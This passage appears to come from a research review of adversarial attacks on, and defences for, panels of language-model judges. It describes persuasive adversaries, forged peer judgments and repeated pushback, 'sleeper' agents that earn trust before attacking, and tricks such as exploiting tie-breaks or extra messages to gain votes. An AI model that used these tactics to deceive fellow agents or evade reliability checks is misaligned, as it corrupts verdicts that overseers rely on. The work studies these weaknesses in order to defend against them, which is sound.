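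The judges that gave way did not become much less confident. On changed verdicts, the probability that a model gave to the authority's answer rose by 0.72 to 0.99 on average, while its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen shifted by at most 0.21. Checking for low confidence would therefore miss many of the persuaded judges. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) designed a measure for this problem in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. One agent gives a true answer, another forcefully defends a false one, and the measure tracks how often the false answer wins, taking the judge's confidence into account.

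An agent can also seem expert by arguing more competently, without claiming any rank. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* uses model size as a stand-in for this competence. On difficult exam questions, a Qwen2.5 7B agent facing three adversaries was right 29.9% of the time when they ran on the same model and 22.6% when they ran on the 14B version. With GPT-4o adversaries it was right 25.2% of the time, so the larger Qwen model did more harm than a generally stronger model from another family. The paper suggests that agents find arguments in their own family's style more persuasive. That would be a weakness in a panel made of copies of one model, but the pattern did not hold on every task.

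An agent can have this kind of influence without trying to deceive. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counts how often agents cited a peer's reasoning when they changed a verdict. Qwen-VL cited reasoning from Grok-4.20 for 324 changes. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three agents and changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. The counts rely on the agents' own accounts of why they changed, which may be wrong, but they suggest that an agent can be influential because it rarely changes its verdict, and an adversary would have good reason to behave the same way.

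### Length and rhetoric

The same experiments with a deciding agent tested whether a longer argument is more persuasive. A single adversary wrote anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. On the race and ethnicity questions with a stated answer, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 81.2% as the adversary's argument grew from about 58 words to about 253. Where the right answer was "unknown", length made no difference to this model. On exam questions, its accuracy never fell by more than 1.7 points.

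*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* concludes that one wordy adversary can be as disruptive as several brief ones, but its results show a smaller effect from wordiness. On those race and ethnicity questions, three paragraphs from one adversary lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score by about ten points, whereas a second adversary with a single sentence lowered it by 18.

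The style of argument also had a mixed effect. Three adversaries stressed either their credibility, their logic or the emotional side of the matter. None of these styles reliably lowered the 7B model's accuracy more than three plainly worded adversaries did. The 14B model lost up to seven further points on bias questions without a stated answer, but none on those with one. On exam questions, it was more easily swayed by appeals to credibility and logic. One plausible explanation is that an elaborate argument can mislead a model only if the model is capable enough to follow it.

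*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*) studied a single persuasive adversary in a debate. The adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Those figures alone do not show how much its arguments contributed, because a wrong vote also lowers accuracy. In a panel of three whose honest members are right 80% of the time, replacing one member with an adversary that always votes wrong and never argues lowers accuracy from 89.6% to 64%.

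The better evidence is that the harm grew when the adversary had help with its arguments. It could generate several arguments and use the best, or draw on retrieved documents, which made its claims more credible even when the documents were poor. Kraidia and colleagues also found that extra agents, extra rounds and simple defensive instructions did not reliably help. Extra agents do help against a fixed number of silent adversaries. But when adversaries argue, each new honest agent is also another agent they can persuade, so counting votes is most misleading here.

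### False reports of what others concluded

An adversary that cannot win an argument may still misreport how other panel members judged. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, tested this on seven models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and decided which answer was better. Before giving its final verdict, it also read a short statement about the disputed detail, presented as another panel member's independent judgment. In the attack, a model outside the panel wrote the statement to be plausible, confident and false.

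On the larger dataset, forged statements overturned 35.4% of verdicts that had been correct, while real mistakes by panel members overturned 23.6%. The two rates aren't quite comparable because the forgeries differed from the real mistakes in length and style, and Shu doesn't claim that forgery itself causes the difference. Rates for the seven judges ranged from 17.1% to 47.9%.

As a control, Shu showed judges a statement they had made themselves, once under their own name and once as a peer's. The label changed the share of overturned verdicts by 0.17 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The judges responded to what the statement claimed about the image, and the name attached to it had no measurable effect. This is good when the source is irrelevant, but it also means a forger does not have to imitate anyone in particular.

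The proposed defence uses votes that the forger cannot see or change. All judges first answer the question about the disputed detail independently. Before a judge reads a quoted statement, the system compares the statement with the majority of the other judges' answers and discards it if the two disagree. This blocked 84.9% of the forged statements that were false and wrongly discarded 4.9% of correct statements by real peers. The accuracy lost to the attack fell from 20.3 points to 0.5.

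The check works only when the majority of independent voters is right. On the kind of misleading report described earlier, where about five of seven honest agents err even without an attacker, the majority would approve a false statement and reject a true one. The defence also assumes that the attacker controls the quotation but none of the independent votes. An attacker who also had votes could weaken both the majority and the check that depends on it.

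### Pressure that continues

An adversary on a panel can keep arguing through several rounds of discussion. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measures how long models keep their verdicts when challenged. Nine recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 14 tasks covering safety, toxicity, political answers and whether a text was written by AI. After each verdict, the judge faced a challenge: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or a made-up report that other reviewers disagreed. The challenge was then repeated for ten turns. In another version, a second model argued against the verdict and adapted to the judge's replies.

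Asking again without any pressure changed 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Scripted pushback changed 25–71%, and the arguing model changed 62–91%. The 62–91% range is across tasks, from toxicity to AI-written text, both rated on a five-point scale. The false report of disagreement changed the most verdicts in the first turn, about 27% compared with about 20% for each of the other challenges, but it changed few more after the fourth turn. The arguing model did no better than the milder challenges at first, but it kept changing verdicts in every later turn. Limiting the number of rounds might therefore protect more against an adversary that adapts than against one that repeats itself.

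*Jagged Judges* measured these rates on items chosen because judges were likely to be uncertain about them, and no one defended the original verdict. In a panel, honest agents can rebut an adversary's arguments, so one adversary would presumably have less effect.

Among the predictors that were easy to compute, the nine judges' initial level of agreement best predicted which verdicts would change. When the margin is narrow, a false ballot can flip the verdict, and the judges also tend to be easier to persuade. An adversary's vote and its arguments therefore tend to work on the same reports. Hu and Qu's judges gave way most on items they had rated entirely harmless, which suggests that weaker models may not follow this pattern.

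### When the panel cannot decide

Besides causing wrong verdicts, an adversary can keep a panel from reaching any verdict. In the number-agreement game that Berdoz and colleagues ran, a single adversary among eight honest agents made agreement collapse, usually because the 50 rounds ran out.

The honest agents failed because they did not settle on one number, not because of the voting rule. The game ended once two thirds of all agents voted to stop. Even with four adversaries, the eight honest agents made up exactly two thirds of the group, so they could have ended the game without any adversarial votes. The adversaries could affect agreement only through the numbers and reasons they put forward, and they could not send different messages to different agents, which is a standard tactic in attacks of this kind.

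The adversaries were told to prevent agreement, and a game that timed out counted as a win for them, so it is unsurprising that they stalled the group and rarely steered it to an invalid number. The experiment shows that stalling is easy, but it provides little evidence about how easily an adversary could get a group to adopt a particular number. Even without adversaries, the rate of valid agreement fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16.

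*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* scores the two harms separately. A team leader works on a problem with an advisor that gives misleading advice, and each run ends with the leader rejecting the wrong answer, accepting it or reaching no decision. A single accuracy score would not distinguish the last two outcomes.

For the seven agents, the difference between a deadlock and a wrong verdict depends on what happens to a report without a verdict. If the company may publish unless the panel fails the report, a deadlock serves the company as well as a pass would. If publication requires a pass, a deadlock serves a competitor. But a deadlock is visible, so someone can call in a human reviewer, whereas a wrong verdict looks like any other verdict. If a reviewer is available and deadlocks are rare, it makes sense to accept some deadlocks in exchange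 for fewer wrong verdicts. An adversary that can cause deadlocks at will could make the reviewer a bottleneck.

### When a judge should change its verdict

Judges that never changed their answers would resist adversaries' arguments, but they would also lose the benefits of discussion. On science and engineering questions, GPT-4o was right 46.8% of the time alone and 53.8% of the time after reading responses from five honest peers. With two adversaries among the five, it was still right 47.8% of the time, and it did worse than alone only when three of the five were adversaries.

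Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue from law that each party has a right to a hearing, and that a hearing is pointless if it cannot change the judge's mind. But a judge who always sides with the better advocate is deciding on the lawyers' skill. To measure how much advocacy sways model judges, they took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which appeal judges had disagreed. Models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side, and other models judged the cases, so a verdict that changed with the advocate in the same case would show that the judge was responding to the advocacy.

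The models' response to a better advocate may still be justified, since the advocate may have found a better legal point. Suttle and Lillis therefore also examine legal content and rhetorical form separately, reverse the order of the arguments, and compare the models' reactions with human experts' ratings of the arguments. A verdict that changes because of the legal content is easier to defend than one that changes because of the order. Split decisions have no agreed right answer, so the verdicts cannot be checked for correctness to settle the question.

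Where right answers exist, there is a simple test. Suppose a judge is right with probability p, and someone challenges every verdict it gives. Let a be the chance that it gives up a wrong verdict and b the chance that it gives up a right one. With two possible verdicts, its accuracy after the challenge is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

which is higher than p only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p). A judge that is right 80% of the time has to be more than four times as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one. The more accurate the judge, the harder it is for indiscriminate challenges to improve it.

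The same formula helps explain why successful pressure nearly always did more harm than good in *Jagged Judges*. The challenger always argued against the first verdict. If a judge is right on 80% of items and gives way equally often whether it is right or wrong, 80% of its changes will be for the worse. Judges that cannot tell good challenges from bad ones would therefore produce this result, even if they were not especially drawn to bad ones. An adversary in a panel is a harsher test because it challenges only correct verdicts, so every concession loses a correct verdict.

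Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, propose that agents should change position because an argument is valid, not because the speaker is confident or many others agree. They used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either, which let them check each step of the reasoning. Reasoning that followed valid arguments was the strongest predictor of improvement. Majority pressure discouraged agents from correcting errors on their own, though effective teams did overturn a wrong consensus.

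Forbidding a judge to consider how many others agree seems too strict when the judge cannot check the argument itself. Suppose one of the seven agents thinks the report should fail, three others say it should pass, and all four are independently right 80% of the time. If good and bad reports are equally common, the odds are 16 to 1 that the three are right, and the agent should defer to them. If the three are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, they count as one vote and the odds are even. If they are adversaries, their agreement is not evidence that the report should pass. The agent usually cannot tell which case it faces, and Hu and Qu's judges had no information about the six peers they followed.

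A vote taken after discussion can mislead even when agents have good reason to change their minds. If all seven agents hear the same claim and reasonably accept it, the panel votes 7–0, but the unanimity may rest on a single claim that nobody checked. Votes cast before the discussion, or sealed until it ends, would record what each agent thought on its own. That record would show that an agent had changed its mind, but not why. The agent may have found a better argument about the report or accepted a different idea of what the panel was supposed to decide.

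## Counting and weighting votes to limit adversaries

Some defences keep the criterion and change only how a panel collects or combines votes. The simplest, used when agents give scores, replaces the average.

### Averages that resist extreme scores

Suppose five agents score a report from 0 to 10 and submit 7, 7, 8, 8 and 0. The mean is 6 and the median is 7. If the report needs 7 to pass, the single zero makes it fail under the mean but not under the median.

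If a second agent also gives 0 instead of 8, the mean drops to 4.4, but the median is still 7. With a third zero, the median is 0. The median's breakdown point, the share of adversaries at which they can dictate the verdict, is therefore one half. Below that point, the median of an odd-sized panel always lies between the lowest and highest honest scores, but adversaries can still pull it toward either end. If the three honest agents give 3, 8 and 8 and two adversaries give 0, the median is 3, the lowest honest score.

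Agents often score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and clarity, so each ballot is a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the ballots. Each ballot can be pictured as pulling the result towards itself. Under the mean, this pull grows with distance, whereas under the geometric median it is equally strong for every ballot, so a distant one has no extra influence. For a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

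*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes the geometric median for panels of language models and proves an upper bound on its error. Let N be the number of judges, d the number of qualities, σ the typical size of an honest judge's error and α the average share of corrupted ballots. Part of the error shrinks in proportion to σ√(d/N) as the panel grows, and part remains as long as some ballots are corrupted. The bound depends on corruption through a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1 with no corruption, is 5 when 40% of ballots are corrupted, and grows without limit as α approaches one half.

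This guarantee is weak for small panels. It holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where β is a safety margin and α + β must be below one half. For seven judges, this lower bound cannot exceed 58%, even without corruption. The version for judges that tend to fail together guarantees nothing for seven judges at the correlation Acharya and colleagues measured.

Acharya and colleagues took the scores of 13 open models on three benchmarks and corrupted up to half of them. When corrupted judges gave each quality either the lowest or the highest score at random, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the mean's. The mean did better when the errors were ordinary noise around the right score. With 30% of ballots corrupted by random extreme scores, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total had a lower error than a single judge with 675 billion.

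In a conference abstract, Acharya and colleagues claim much larger gains, of one to three orders of magnitude, for this attack and for another in which corrupted scores can be arbitrarily large. Gains of that size are plausible for the second attack, but a program that rejects scores outside the scale would stop most of it. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge in five can move the mean by at most 2 points, and one in seven by at most 1.4. The theorem that one bad judge can bias the mean without limit relies on scores far outside any such scale.

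Some extreme scores come from failed outputs rather than from an adversary. The smallest judge, Gemma 4B, gave unreadable output on 33% of one benchmark's multilingual prompts, and the software recorded each failure as a row of zeros. Counting these failures as abstentions would be simpler than looking for an averaging method that they don't distort.

None of this helps the seven agents who vote "pass" or "fail". If "pass" is 1 and "fail" is 0, the median is the majority verdict, and four adversaries still decide it.

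### Weighting agents by their record

Votes from more accurate agents should count for more. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that when independent voters choose between two options, the best weight for a voter with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) builds on this result. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that guesses at random gets 0. An agent that is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, so the panel treats its "pass" as evidence for "fail".

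Negative weights can make a panel accurate even when most of its members are adversaries. Suppose four of the seven agents are adversaries that vote wrong 90% of the time, and the three honest ones are 80% accurate. If all seven err independently, a simple majority is right on 19.7% of reports, and a vote with the correct weights is right on 99.1%. If the four adversaries always vote alike, the weighted vote is right on 90%, because their reversed votes outweigh the honest ones and decide every result.

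Adversaries can also exploit ballot reversal. If the four find out that the panel reverses their ballots, they can vote correctly and make every verdict wrong. Ignoring their ballots is safer, because the three honest agents then decide by majority and are right 89.6% of the time, whatever the adversaries do. Both methods require the panel to know which agents to distrust. The panel can't learn this from the ballots alone, because if four agents keep disagreeing with three, the pattern looks the same whichever group is honest.

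Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, get this information from an outside judge, GPT-4o mini. Every agent starts with the same credibility score, for example 0.5, and the system updates it after each question:

1. The agents answer, and may exchange messages and revise their answers.
2. A coordinating model reads the answers and the credibility scores and writes the final answer.
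3. The outside judge gives that answer a reward r between −1 and 1.
4. The judge reads the conversation and estimates C, each agent's share in producing the answer.
5. The system multiplies each agent's credibility by 1 + ηCr, where η sets the speed of learning.

An agent that contributes heavily to wrong answers therefore loses credibility. Ebrahimi and colleagues' printed examples follow a slightly different rule, which measures an agent's share of the contribution relative to the average. After one wrong answer, the credibility of an agent that contributed nothing rose from 0.484 to 0.494, while that of an agent with twice the average share fell from 0.403 to 0.395. An agent can thus gain credibility by not contributing to a wrong answer, even if it does nothing to prevent it.

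Most of the tests used five small models, three of them adversarial. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 65% to 75.5%. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 23% to 43% with the agents arranged in a chain. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed within two points of 31% as the number of adversaries rose from one to four, but it had little room to fall because guessing among four options gives 25%.

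On arithmetic, a plain majority vote beat credibility scoring despite the three adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the adversaries sometimes switching to the right answer and to the judge making mistakes when it divided the credit. Because the adversaries evidently did not always stick to wrong answers, these results are weak evidence of how either method would perform against an adversarial majority that did.

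The method also depends heavily on its judge. With Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, although it had a reference solution. A more capable judge would fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving the task directly to the judge might then make more sense. The panel is still worth having if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if the judge is too expensive to use on every case after the scores have stabilized.

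Votes can also be weighted by confidence, which requires no track record. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* uses a probe to estimate each agent's confidence and gives information from more confident agents more weight as it passes through the network. This weighting produced the result mentioned earlier for six faulty agents out of seven. It can work if faulty agents are less sure of their answers than sound ones, but an adversary can claim to be certain if the weights rely on stated confidence. Among the honest agents that Stan and Napoletano tested, average stated confidence was about 83% and accuracy about 73%. Weighting their votes by stated confidence gave 73.2% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for a plain vote.

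### Learning how each agent errs

An agent can have high accuracy even if its votes contain no information. Suppose the company's agent votes "pass" on every report and 70% of reports are good. It is right 70% of the time, so a panel that weights votes by accuracy alone gives it a positive weight. A table of its errors would show that it votes "pass" equally often on good and bad reports, and a panel using that table would ignore its vote.

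Stan and Napoletano tested both kinds of weighting on panels of three models. The agents propose answers, then spend two rounds proposing again, challenging a message or conceding to one. The aggregator does not use the text of the arguments. It counts proposals and concessions for an answer and challenges against it. On about 25 questions with known answers, it measures how often each agent's moves favor the correct answer. On new questions, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the moves according to each agent's measured reliability.

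In one of their examples, the correct answer is "true" and two adversaries argue for "false". The adversaries have measured reliabilities of 0.21 and 0.29, and the honest agent has 0.60. The honest agent switches to "false" once under pressure, then goes back to "true". A majority vote gives "false". The aggregator gives "true" with 89% probability, and about two thirds of its evidence comes from the adversaries' moves, which it counts as evidence against the answer they argue for.

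The fuller version learns a table for each agent, giving the probability that the agent supports each answer when a particular answer is correct. The results below show the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. The qualified majority counts only agents that did better than chance on the labelled questions. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learned weights from the same labels.

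| Method | Claims, no adversary | Claims, 1 of 3 | Claims, 2 of 3 | PubMedQA, 1 of 3 | PubMedQA, 2 of 3 | MMLU, 1 of 3 | MMLU, 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 73.4 | 57.3 | 36.9 | 44.2 | 20.9 | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| Qualified majority | 72.6 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 76.7 | 68.3 |
| One reliability per agent | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 47.1 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
| Error table per agent | 75.8 | 81.2 | 89.2 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
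| Logistic regression | 75.1 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 81.3 | 74.3 |

On true-or-false claims, the panel with error tables was right more often with two adversaries than with none, because the adversaries' prompts included the correct answer so that they could argue against it. When there are only two options, an agent that reliably avoids the correct answer reveals it. A real adversary has to work out the answer for itself, so reversing its votes can't reveal more than it knows. The fall in the majority's accuracy is realistic for a well-informed adversary, but the rise above 75.8% is partly an artifact of the experiment.

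Error tables helped most on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions whose answers are always "yes", "no" or "maybe". On MMLU, the options are lettered A to D and the letters mean something different in each question, so there is less of a pattern to learn. When Stan and Napoletano shuffled the PubMedQA labels separately for each question, the error-table method lost ten points with two adversaries, erasing its lead over logistic regression.

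Without labelled questions, the same approach can favor the adversaries. An unsupervised version, which infers reliability from agreement alone, scored 17.8% on claims and 0.1% on MMLU with two adversaries. Labelled questions show which group to trust, but they have to come from someone the adversaries don't control, so they are as important to protect as the votes.

### Flaws in the tests

In early tests by Stan and Napoletano, adversaries told to maintain their position made about 2.9 proposals per question, while honest agents made one. Because the software counted messages instead of agents, the extra proposals exaggerated both the attack's effect on majority voting, whose accuracy fell to 29%, and the benefit of reliability weighting, whose accuracy rose to 99.6%. Limiting each agent to one move per round removed the effect. A working panel needs a similar limit, or an adversary could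 gain votes by repeating itself.

Ties also distorted the results. In up to 22% of PubMedQA predictions with two adversaries, logistic regression gave two answers the same score. The software then picked the first in alphabetical order, which happened to match the adversaries' choices unusually often. Breaking ties at random raised the method's accuracy from 64.3% to about 75%. Without that correction, error tables would have appeared to beat logistic regression by about 20 points instead of nine. An adversary can plan for a fixed tie-break, such as Kaesberg's default to the first agent.

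A defence can also look strong because the attack never reaches it. Stan and Napoletano included a method that ignores the panel and combines six answers from one model, so its accuracy on claims stayed at 73.6% regardless of how many panel members were adversarial. When the attack instead targeted the model that wrote the six answers, the method's accuracy collapsed. It is fairer to compare weighting by reliability with a method in which a model read all three agents' arguments and wrote an answer. With the same two adversaries, that method fell from 71.8% to 48.3%, while weighting by reliability fell only from 75.1% to 73.4%.

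### Sealed ballots and filtered messages

Even a well-chosen weight helps less if adversaries have persuaded the honest agents. With one adversary, honest agents switched to its answer 10.9% of the time on claims and 18.6% of the time on PubMedQA. Stan and Napoletano therefore repeated their analysis using only the answers agents gave before any discussion, and accuracy was higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. On claims with two adversaries, a panel with one reliability per agent scored 93.3% using first answers and 73.6% using the full discussion.

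Sealed ballots protect these first answers. In a commit-reveal vote, each agent combines its ballot with a secret random number and publishes a scrambled version called a hash. After all the hashes are published, the agents reveal their ballots and numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that no one changed a vote. Without the random number, anyone could work out a "pass" or "fail" ballot early by hashing both words and seeing which one matched. If all the agents trust one program to collect the ballots, it can simply keep them hidden until the last one arrives.

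*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulated 100 agents deciding which contributions to accept into a shared knowledge base. The full system combined sealed ballots with reputation weights and several other rules. Under moderate attack, its precision (the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance) was 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for a majority vote. Under heavy attack, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Sealing the ballots contributed most, at 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points, while reputation weights added 3.2 points under moderate attack and 6.9 under heavy attack.

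The simulated agents in Johnson's model followed seven set patterns of behaviour, so the benefit of sealing depends on how strongly the model makes them copy each other. The first-answer results from Stan and Napoletano are better evidence about language models, and they also support sealing.

A sealed ballot can still be false, and sealing can't help if a hidden instruction in the report has already reached every agent. There also has to be a rule for agents that refuse to reveal their ballots. Otherwise an adversary could wait for the other ballots, see that it is losing and block the verdict by withholding its own.

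When agents need to communicate, each can filter the messages it receives. It writes its own answer first, checks each message against its own reasoning, discards those that seem unreliable and revises its answer using the rest. This works without a central vote counter or a record of past behaviour, but it requires enough direct links between honest agents that adversaries can't cut them off from each other. Filtering also depends on the agent's own judgment, so an agent that has misread the report may discard the message that would have corrected it.

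### Adversaries that earn trust first

An agent's track record can expose it as an adversary only if it has already misbehaved. Stan and Napoletano tested "sleepers", which act honestly on the labelled questions and attack afterwards. With two sleepers among three agents, weighting votes by reliability was right on only 17% of claims, compared with 37% for a plain majority vote, because the sleepers had gained high weights before they attacked.

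Updating the weights helps, but not immediately. Accuracy recovered to 45% when 20% of the labelled questions came from after the sleepers turned, and to 56% when 30% did. With error tables, accuracy recovered more slowly, to 26% at the 20% mark, but it reached 90% when all the labelled questions came from after the change, compared with 72% for weights. By the 20% mark, the tables had shifted by more than twice the amount expected from chance, so an operator who checked them could have noticed the change before the tables were accurate enough to counter it.

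An adversary can also evade error tables by changing which wrong answers it prefers. When Stan and Napoletano trained the tables on one pattern of wrong answers and tested them on another, accuracy with two adversaries fell to between 53% and 58%. Using a single reliability value for each agent gave a lower best accuracy but steadier results, because it only requires bad agents to stay unreliable.

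Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test sleepers, but the examples in their paper suggest that a sleeper's credibility would fall slowly. An agent with twice the average share in a wrong answer lost about 2% of its score. At that rate, it could help produce about 34 wrong answers before its score halved.

In Johnson's system, the evidence behind a reputation score loses about 1% of its weight per round. New behaviour can therefore change the score more easily, though the decay alone doesn't lower it. An agent with a long perfect record that began voting wrong in every round would still take about 70 rounds to fall to a score of 0.5, assuming the system recognised the votes as wrong. But an agent gains reputation when its vote matches the final decision, so adversaries that control the decision would gain reputation by voting wrong together.

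A sleeper gains no extra influence from past good behaviour under voting rules that ignore track records, such as a median, a simple majority or a sealed vote with equal weights. With the weights given earlier, a sleeper with a 99% accuracy record would have a weight of 4.6, more than the combined weight of three honest agents with 80% accuracy. Capping the weights limits this damage but also reduces the benefit of identifying good judges. If labels are scarce or agents can easily change their behaviour, sealed ballots with equal weights are probably safer, as long as adversaries are in the minority.

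An adversary may also vote correctly every time but use the discussion to persuade the other agents to accept a looser reading of the criterion. No choice of weights can correct for this, because the honest agents are then voting on a different question.

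## How the criterion moves, by accident or on purpose

An agent's vote depends on what it finds in the report and on the standard it applies to those findings. That standard amounts to the verdicts the agent would give on every possible report, apart from random errors. Criterion drift is an unannounced change in those verdicts, whether or not the wording of the criterion changes. Drift can be measured from the standard the operator set out or from the one the panel applied when the operator tested it.

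Suppose the report says that a new heat pump cuts energy use by 30% and cites an engineering article. The article is real and covers similar pumps, but it doesn't contain that figure or anything a reader could calculate it from. The report fails the criterion "every factual claim is supported by a cited source", though it would pass the looser standard "plausible and well cited". If the seven agents start with the stated criterion and end up applying the looser one, the criterion has drifted.

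An agent applying the original standard will also vote "pass" if it misreads the article and thinks the figure is there. Pointing out that the figure is missing should distinguish this mistake from drift. An agent that made a mistake will change its vote, while an agent that has drifted will agree that the figure is missing and still vote "pass".

The operator may also decide that the criterion is too strict, rewrite it and tell everyone. Anyone can then see when the standard changed, and the operator can judge earlier reports again under the new wording. If the criterion drifts unannounced, two reports may get the same verdict under different standards, and nobody knows which reports to judge again.

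Language models sometimes change a verdict when nothing else has changed, so one changed vote is weak evidence of drift. A test for drift has to compare how often verdicts change under the new conditions with how often they change when the panel repeats the task under the same conditions.

Drift can happen in at least five ways:

- Someone edits the wording, for example from "supported by" to "consistent with".
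- The wording stays the same, but the agents come to read it differently.
- The operator replaces the model behind an agent, and the new model draws the line elsewhere.
- The discussion slides to another question, such as whether the report is useful.
- The agents stop using a verdict that the rules allow, such as "disputed" for a claim on which the cited sources conflict.

### The same words, read differently

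Researchers first described the problem in people. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term "criteria drift" after watching nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. A model suggests criteria, which the user can edit. The user then grades sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

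The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. A study of nine people working on one task can't prove this, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. For example, whoever wrote the seven agents' criterion may not think about common knowledge until a report states without a source that water boils at 100°C.

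These participants may well have ended with better criteria than they started with. But unless a grader regrades the earlier outputs, a grade depends partly on when the output came up, and a tool that selects checks to match the grades is matching a mixture of standards.

Language-model agents also change their criteria when they can choose them. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of 20 deals, and one had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, every agent scored how much it trusted the others. In one version, the agents chose their own criteria for trust and stated the weight they gave each one.

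The researchers sorted these criteria into eight types of behaviour and a category for the rest. Agents changed their weights from one game to the next in 98.3–99.1% of cases, and on average moved 29–34% of the weight to a different category. For example, an agent would move 30% of the weight if it went from 50% consistency, 30% compromise and 20% constructive proposals to 20%, 60% and 20%. Averages would have hidden most of this movement, since consistency and compromise together received 73–77% of the weight overall.

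Some of the change may be noise, because the models ran with a setting that makes their output vary, and some may be a sensible response to the different evidence in each game. The agents also reported the weights themselves, and those reports may not match how they reached their scores. The criteria were for trusting a negotiating partner, so the figures don't carry over directly to judging a report.

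It is also unclear whether the changing criteria made the judgments worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the saboteur its lowest trust score in about 98% of assessments when it chose its own criteria, compared with 74–77% when it had to use five prescribed measures of behaviour. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the opposite pattern, with 75–89% for its own criteria and 96–97% for the prescribed ones. The agents still chose how to weight the prescribed measures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reweighting. Sarker and colleagues do show that an operator who lets agents choose the criteria shouldn't expect them to choose the same ones each time.

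### Edits to the wording

A good judge should respond to some edits to a policy and ignore others. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether judges do both. They gave each judge a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, and asked whether the behaviour was safe. Then they edited the policy but not the record.

Some of the edits kept the meaning. One reordered clauses, another replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", and a third moved the exceptions from the body of the policy into a section at the front. All three annotators had to agree that such an edit preserved six aspects of the meaning, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof. Other edits changed the meaning, including one that softened "must not" to "should avoid". In a separate test, a lenient policy replaced a strict one that covered the same risks.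 For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations".

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The two middle columns give the change beyond what repeating the same prompt produced, so a negative figure means the edit changed fewer verdicts than repetition did.

| Judge | Same prompt repeated | Exceptions moved | "Must not" softened | Strict policy made lenient |
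|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0 |

When the policy became lenient, all but one of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the policy clearly affects the judges' verdicts. The number of changes is harder to interpret. The researchers had filled half of their main sample from this dataset with items that human annotators labeled differently under a strict and a lenient standard. If the 200 items in this test had the same balance, a judge that applied both standards as the annotators did would have changed about half its verdicts. DeepSeek changed many more and Claude Haiku many fewer. The lenient policy may not have matched the annotators' lenient standard, but the same edit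 changed far more verdicts for some judges than for others. Even an announced revision could therefore leave the members of a panel applying different standards.

Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless edits with comparable strength. For Claude Haiku and Gemini, making the policy lenient changed about five times as many verdicts as moving the exceptions did, and the ratio was higher for the other judges. Still, moving the exceptions should have changed nothing, and it clearly affected three of the four small judges. Merely restructuring sentences had a larger effect on Gemini, at 10.4%.

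GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model in the test, changed no more verdicts after these harmless edits than after simple repetition. The paper still rates it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut items after an edit that kept the meaning. But that percentage includes verdicts that would have changed without an edit, so for this model it mostly measures randomness, which is a real weakness but a different one from sensitivity to harmless edits.

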